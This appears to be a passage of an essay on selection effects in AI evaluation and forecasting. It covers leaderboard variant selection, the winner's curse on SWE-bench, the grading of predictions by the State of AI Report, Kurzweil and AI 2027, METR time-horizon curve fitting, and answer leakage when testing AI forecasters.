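Singh and colleagues wanted the leaderboard to publish every variant's score, forbid developers from withdrawing scores, and limit how many variants a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. LMArena instead promised that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), drops the threshold of ten and marks a score as preliminary whenever the votes came before release. Developers who list a model early must also confirm in writing that they will release the same one. They may still test several variants and get the results privately.

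New votes can correct a score inflated by luck. If luck adds 12.7 points to a score based on 3,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes reduces the inflation to 7.6 points, and discarding the old votes removes it entirely. But readers still don't learn how many variants the developer tried.

### Which model comes first

Even if every developer submitted one model and published every score, the top score would on average overstate the model's ability, because a model is more likely to finish first when the questions happen to suit it. This effect is called the winner's curse. It also occurs on private benchmarks, where developers can't train on the questions.

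Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model combined with the software that runs it. Two entries, both built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, tied for first place with 396 tasks solved (79.2%), and the third-place entry solved 394. A score near 79% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, or nine tasks, so a two-task gap is weak evidence that one entry is better than another.

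Their correction treats the 500 tasks as a sample from a larger set of similar ones. A computer draws 268 of them at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks the entries on that draw. It then measures how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds the same entry's score on all 500. After 5,000 draws, it averages the excess and multiplies by √(268/500), since a full-sized test is less noisy. Draws of 500 would preserve too much of the chance differences between close competitors, while smaller draws add enough noise to obscure them. The resulting correction is 0.9 points, which lowers the leaders' score to 78.3%.

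Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, picking the leader on one half and scoring it on the other. The leader's score was off by 2.4 points on average before correction and 0.7 after. The split can also be used instead of the correction, since a score from tasks that played no part in choosing the winner isn't inflated by the choice. However, each half has fewer tasks, so its scores are noisier.

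The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of the increases were smaller than 0.9 points. The comparison is rough because the 0.9 figure applies to the February 2026 leaderboard and each earlier record was probably inflated too. Some of the small increases may have been real improvements, but an increase of that size is poor evidence that the new leader is better than the old one.

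Rank intervals account for the order of the models as well as their scores. Each of the two leaders came first in about 30% of the draws, and the third-placed entry came first in 26%. Each leader's plausible ranks run from first to sixth. Grouping entries with overlapping ranges puts 13 of the 173 in the top tier if the ranges cover 80% of the draws, and 29 if more cautious ranges cover 99%.

Calculating such ranges requires each model's result on each task, which many developers don't publish. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that they should publish these results by default. Larger benchmarks would also reduce the inflation, but halving it takes about four times as many tasks.

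Yang and Chen examined an older leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, where ranking 395 models produces 394 claims that one model is better than the next one down. They found that 391 of these claims lacked statistical support, even before allowing for hidden variants. With nearly 400 models on one scale, neighbours are bound to have close scores, and the first may still be clearly better than the hundredth. The result is still a reason not to treat a gain of one place as a finding.

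Yang and Chen ask how many hidden variants would make a lead unconvincing even though it passes the ordinary test. One lead on a later version of the leaderboard was 3.01 standard errors. It would remain convincing with 27 variants even under the Bonferroni correction, which requires about 2.9. The top model's lead on the earlier version was 2.61 standard errors, which is convincing only if the variants were very similar, with a correlation of at least 0.85 on the stricter calculation. Outsiders can't check how similar the variants were, so this method can substitute for disclosure only when a lead is large.

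### Scores and leads that hold up

Published scores can be accurate even when developers choose which ones to show. Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of expert-level science questions, with its own runs of one model from each of eight developers. Six of the published scores were higher than Epoch's, by 0.4 to 2.8 points, but none of the eight differed significantly. Epoch concluded that systematic overestimation is rare.

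The test could have missed a small bias. Epoch's standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so a single score had to be off by at least 4 points to count as significant. One of the eight scores came from an outside evaluator because Mistral hadn't published its own. Six of the seven scores that developers did report were higher than Epoch's. If scores were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least six of seven would be too high 6% of the time. The average excess was 1.1 points, about one standard error of that average. These results are consistent with slight exaggeration on this benchmark, but not with much more. They don't show whether developers leave out benchmarks on which their models did badly, because the scores they do publish could all be accurate.

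Large leads also remain after the corrections. Two of the 14 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues examined had a single clear leader, and in both cases the correction lowered the leader's score by less than 0.2 points. The largest correction was 3.9 points, on a test with only 50 tasks.

Anthropic's Fable 5 led by about 11 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming tasks, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). Xu and colleagues took 0.9 points off the top score in their snapshot of that benchmark, so selection among noisy scores is a poor explanation for an 11-point gap. Yet the same developers' code changes were no more likely to be accepted when they had Fable 5 than during a 19-day suspension of the model. The study's likely explanation is that developers mostly hand over simple, clearly described tasks, which the older model could already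 do.

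## AI forecasts: choosing what counts as a hit

The Texas sharpshooter fallacy can affect forecasts even though they are made before the outcome is known, because many lack clear resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Someone has to decide afterwards what counts as a hit, which predictions belong in the record and which forecasters deserve attention.

### Credit for partial hits

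The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48% if partial hits count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit and 67% if they count as hits.

The choice matters much more for the latest batch. The ten predictions from 2025 produced two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the score is 20%, 45% or 70%, depending on whether partial hits get no credit, half credit or full credit. 2025 was the worst year on record if only full hits count, but it ties with the previous two years if partial hits get full credit.

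The State of AI Report publishes both the 48% and the 57%, keeps the original wording of its predictions and justifies each grade, so readers can redo the count. A partial hit is a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition. For example, the report predicted a backlash against data centres, which did become a campaign issue, but the prediction got only partial credit because it also included an effect on the 2026 election results.

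We can't judge how good the forecasters are from any of the three percentages without knowing how likely the events were. The authors say they mostly predict unlikely events. If the typical event had a 10% chance, 48% would be an outstanding record, but if it had a 50% chance, anyone could have matched that record by guessing.

The 2026 edition added nine predictions, the last of which is "AGI 2027". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that this prediction has no definition. Whoever grades it will have to choose one after seeing what the models can do. By contrast, an expert panel called LEAP defined AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050.

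### Kurzweil's predictions and his chart

In 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil published a long list of predictions for 2009. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, he counted 108 predictions and judged 89 of them (82%) "entirely correct". He called another 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, which brings the total to 94%. His admirers usually cite 86%. The programmer Dan Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026), puts the accuracy of the predictions behind that figure at 7%. The 86% and 7% figures cover the same predictions, so the difference must come from the grading.

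Kurzweil's own defences show how the grades could differ so much. In 2005 he said that computers would disappear by 2010 because they would be small enough to embed in clothing. If smartphones and tablets count as a hit, the prediction was already true when he made it, because people could already buy smartphones and pocket computers. He also defended his prediction that display glasses would project images into the eye, saying that a few such systems existed and he hadn't said they would be common. But he had said that phone translation would be "commonly used", and he defended that prediction by pointing to apps that came out at the end of 2009.

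Kurzweil fairly objected when the blogger Michael Anissimov singled out seven of his 108 predictions as apparently wrong. If those were the only misses, Kurzweil would still have been right 94% of the time. A list of failures is weak evidence about a forecaster's accuracy unless we know how the critic searched for them.

Kurzweil also used a chart to argue that major inventions were arriving ever faster. The gap between them shrinks from thousands of years (agriculture to the wheel) to a few decades (the telephone to the computer). According to Washington Monthly's *The Singularity*, the chart "cheats" by stopping about 30 years before his book came out. Extended to the present, it implied a major invention about every week. Kurzweil replied that both axes were logarithmic, so nobody should extend the line, and that he had meant only to show past acceleration.

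Even the past acceleration depends on which inventions go on the list. Suppose inventions arrive at a steady rate, but the chart includes fewer from the distant past, with one each from 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 800, 400, 200 and 100 years, so invention seems to double in speed at every step.

### Praising the method or grading the date

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra published Biological Anchors, a forecast of when developers would have enough computation to train human-level AI. She estimated how much computation they would need, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain. She also estimated how quickly the available computation would grow, including gains from more efficient algorithms. Her median date was in the 2050s.

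*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls Cotra's Bio Anchors report "incredibly prescient" about scaling and the AI boom, but says that its main date no longer seems plausible. The report's model assumed effective computation would grow 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth was 10.7-fold. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the measured one. Most of the error came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

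Cotra's report is a success if the target was the role of computation and probably a failure if the target was the date. Her readers in 2020 mostly wanted a date, so it would be odd to leave that out of the assessment. But no assessment can be final yet, because the post compares her forecast date with what forecasters now expect, not with when AGI actually arrives.

The post adds that putting the measured growth rates into a later version of the model gives 2030, "which matches the current vibes". Someone with enough inputs to adjust could make many models match current opinion. This correction is more convincing because the new rates came from data and Cotra had written in 2020 that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least, but it doesn't make the original forecast a hit.

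The post also grades one of Cotra's critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky, generously. He had expected AGI sooner, either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would invent a new paradigm. The post calls his reasoning "basically on the mark" although the new paradigm hasn't appeared. A prediction that could come true in either of two ways deserves less credit than one that specified the correct way in advance.

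### The forecaster everyone remembers

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about AI. Scott Alexander, who later worked with him, wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) that it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years". People remember the story because it did well, which raises the question of how many other forecasts might have done well instead.

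Nobody seems to have counted how many people wrote such stories, but the number affects how likely a lucky success is. Suppose a story contains 20 checkable claims, each with an even chance of coming true by luck. One author has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right. If 30 people write such stories, there is a 16% chance that at least one of them will. Real claims are less independent than this, since an author who guesses right about investment could get several other claims right as a result. Kokotajlo has also said that people he knew at OpenAI and Anthropic found the story about right at the time. If so, some of the credit belongs to a view that insiders shared.

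In its favour, the story has a date and makes specific claims, so a critic can grade all of it, including the parts that Alexander called garbled. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from another well-known forecast, the 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The score is three out of four or three out of eight, depending on whether the unsettled predictions count, but the scorecard also specifies in advance what evidence would change each verdict.

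Comparing whole groups is another way to avoid favouring one lucky forecaster. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares the forecasts of superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI researchers, company leaders and Todd himself with 18 months of actual progress. Most expected slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters and the public were furthest off, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd adds that when leaders promised something in six months, it would have been reasonable to expect it in six to 18. He derived that rule in hindsight, and its threefold range makes it easy to satisfy.

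The best check on a forecaster chosen for one success is their next forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a path to superhuman AI in 2027, which they chose as the single most likely year, though their median dates were later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, and in July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, was slightly ahead of the prediction.

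They had some choices in how to grade, and at least one lowered their headline figure. They got 65% by averaging over categories of prediction, but averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%. They were more lenient with the scenario's descriptions of events. It had coding agents taking instructions through office chat programs such as Slack, and the graders counted the "spirit" of this as correct although they didn't think people used agents that way very much.

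### Which line to draw through the points

One of the scenario's main measurements comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported in March 2025 that the horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The AI 2027 forecasters gave roughly 40% probability to a faster curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (They used the horizon for 80% success.)

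If the first doubling takes T months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take T/(1 − 0.9), or 10T, months. The forecasters set T at 4.5 months, so the curve reaches an infinite horizon after 45 months. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, titotal pointed out that this happens wherever the curve starts, even at a nanosecond. The date also depends heavily on the 10%. If each doubling took 5% less time, the curve would become infinite after 90 months, and at 20% it would do so after 22.5 months.

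The critic titotal, a computational physicist, then fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points. Each had three adjustable parameters, and they fitted about equally well. One predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal also noticed that a graph on the AI 2027 website left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The forecasters said that such short horizons weren't meaningful, but they had kept GPT-3.5 at eight seconds while dropping GPT-3 at two, and the curve looked worse with the missing points included. The curve on the graph also wasn't an output of their model.

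The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Fixing those mistakes and other problems moved Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. They still defended faster-than-exponential growth, for a reason that doesn't depend on the fit. An AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. They also said a lower starting point should come with slower doublings at first, which would delay the whole curve.

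Kokotajlo can also reply that he made the prediction beforehand. In a comment under METR's March 2025 post, he wrote that each doubling should take about 10% less time than the one before. But he had already seen the chart, and METR had noted that progress looked faster in 2024 and 2025, so his prediction can be tested only on later models, not on the points in that chart.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached about 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. Starting from one hour, the rival curves give:

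| Assumed growth | Horizon after 20 months |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 4.5 months | 22 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% shorter | 48 hours |

The old seven-month trend was too slow. But 27 hours lies between the other two curves, and METR's estimates have usually been uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. The comparison is also rough because METR changed its tasks and the AI 2027 model adds further acceleration from AI helping with research. Kokotajlo was right that growth would speed up, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the doubling time is still getting shorter.

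The choice of years also matters. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) puts growth at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold (doubling every 7.6 months) before 2024. Starting the trend line in 2024 because growth speeds up there would mean choosing the start date after seeing the data. However, the AI 2027 forecast had already cited a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, so the November figure of 3.6 months confirms an earlier estimate with newer models and harder tasks.

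#### What METR warns about

About nine months after the first chart, one of its main authors published a list of caveats for METR. The horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. METR also mostly builds tasks that models can't do yet but might manage within a year or two, which could bias the selection towards skills about to improve. In the AI 2027 team's newer model, changing only the rate at which doublings get easier could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

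The doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the human times, however, could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Models therefore pass through this range quickly, and some of the apparent acceleration before they reached an hour may be an artifact of the scale, much as exact-match scoring can exaggerate a jump.

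METR's November update also included results that don't fit a simple story of rapid progress. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

With so many measures available, people can reach opposite verdicts on the same forecast. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve they had published. In November 2026, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that events were several months ahead of AI 2027, based on METR's estimate that AI had roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. Less than two weeks later,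 Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario's time horizons were more than 100 times longer than those OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate METR's tasks with ordinary research, but he grades the scenario on different tasks from the ones it used.

### Sampling a sceptic's predictions

Sceptics' records need the same scrutiny. Luu reviewed Ed Zitron, whom he describes as the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen, and found him generally wrong. In 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. He also said someone at Google should lose their job for forecasting that its Gemini chatbot would reach 500 million users. It later reached 750 million.

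Luu began looking at Zitron's record after seeing a Reddit post that mocked it, but worried that the post's author had picked out the failures. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read the posts it linked to. This is better than collecting embarrassing quotes, but the sample isn't random. A chatbot may be more likely to find predictions that people have discussed online, which would favour spectacular failures over dull successes.

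Luu also dropped predictions that were impossible to falsify or almost certain to come true. One was Zitron's prediction that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. The Reddit post had counted it as a failure because OpenAI survived, but OpenAI raised the money, so Zitron was right. Luu left it out because a company that spends more than it earns has few other options. That is reasonable, but it removes a success from Zitron's record, and a forecaster's admirers could use the same rule to remove failures.

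Zitron's record would probably look poor whichever choices were made, because he expressed near certainty about several predictions that failed, and a well-calibrated forecaster should almost never be wrong at that level of confidence. But Luu expects his own review to contain errors and says a team of independent graders would do better. Even a perfect review would cover only one sceptic, chosen partly because he is famous, so it wouldn't show how accurate sceptics are in general.

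### AI systems as forecasters

Researchers often test AI forecasters on questions whose answers are already known, because waiting for new events takes months or years. Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that leaked answers can make such a system look better than it is. The model may have learned the outcome in training, or a search tool may return an article updated after the event. If a system forecasts 60% of outcomes correctly, but a fifth of the test answers have leaked and it gets all of those right, it will score 68%. Removing questions that look contaminated solves the problem only if the researchers find all of them, and if they decide what to remove after seeing the scores, they can shape the result. A safer test is to record the system's answers before the events happen and then grade every one.
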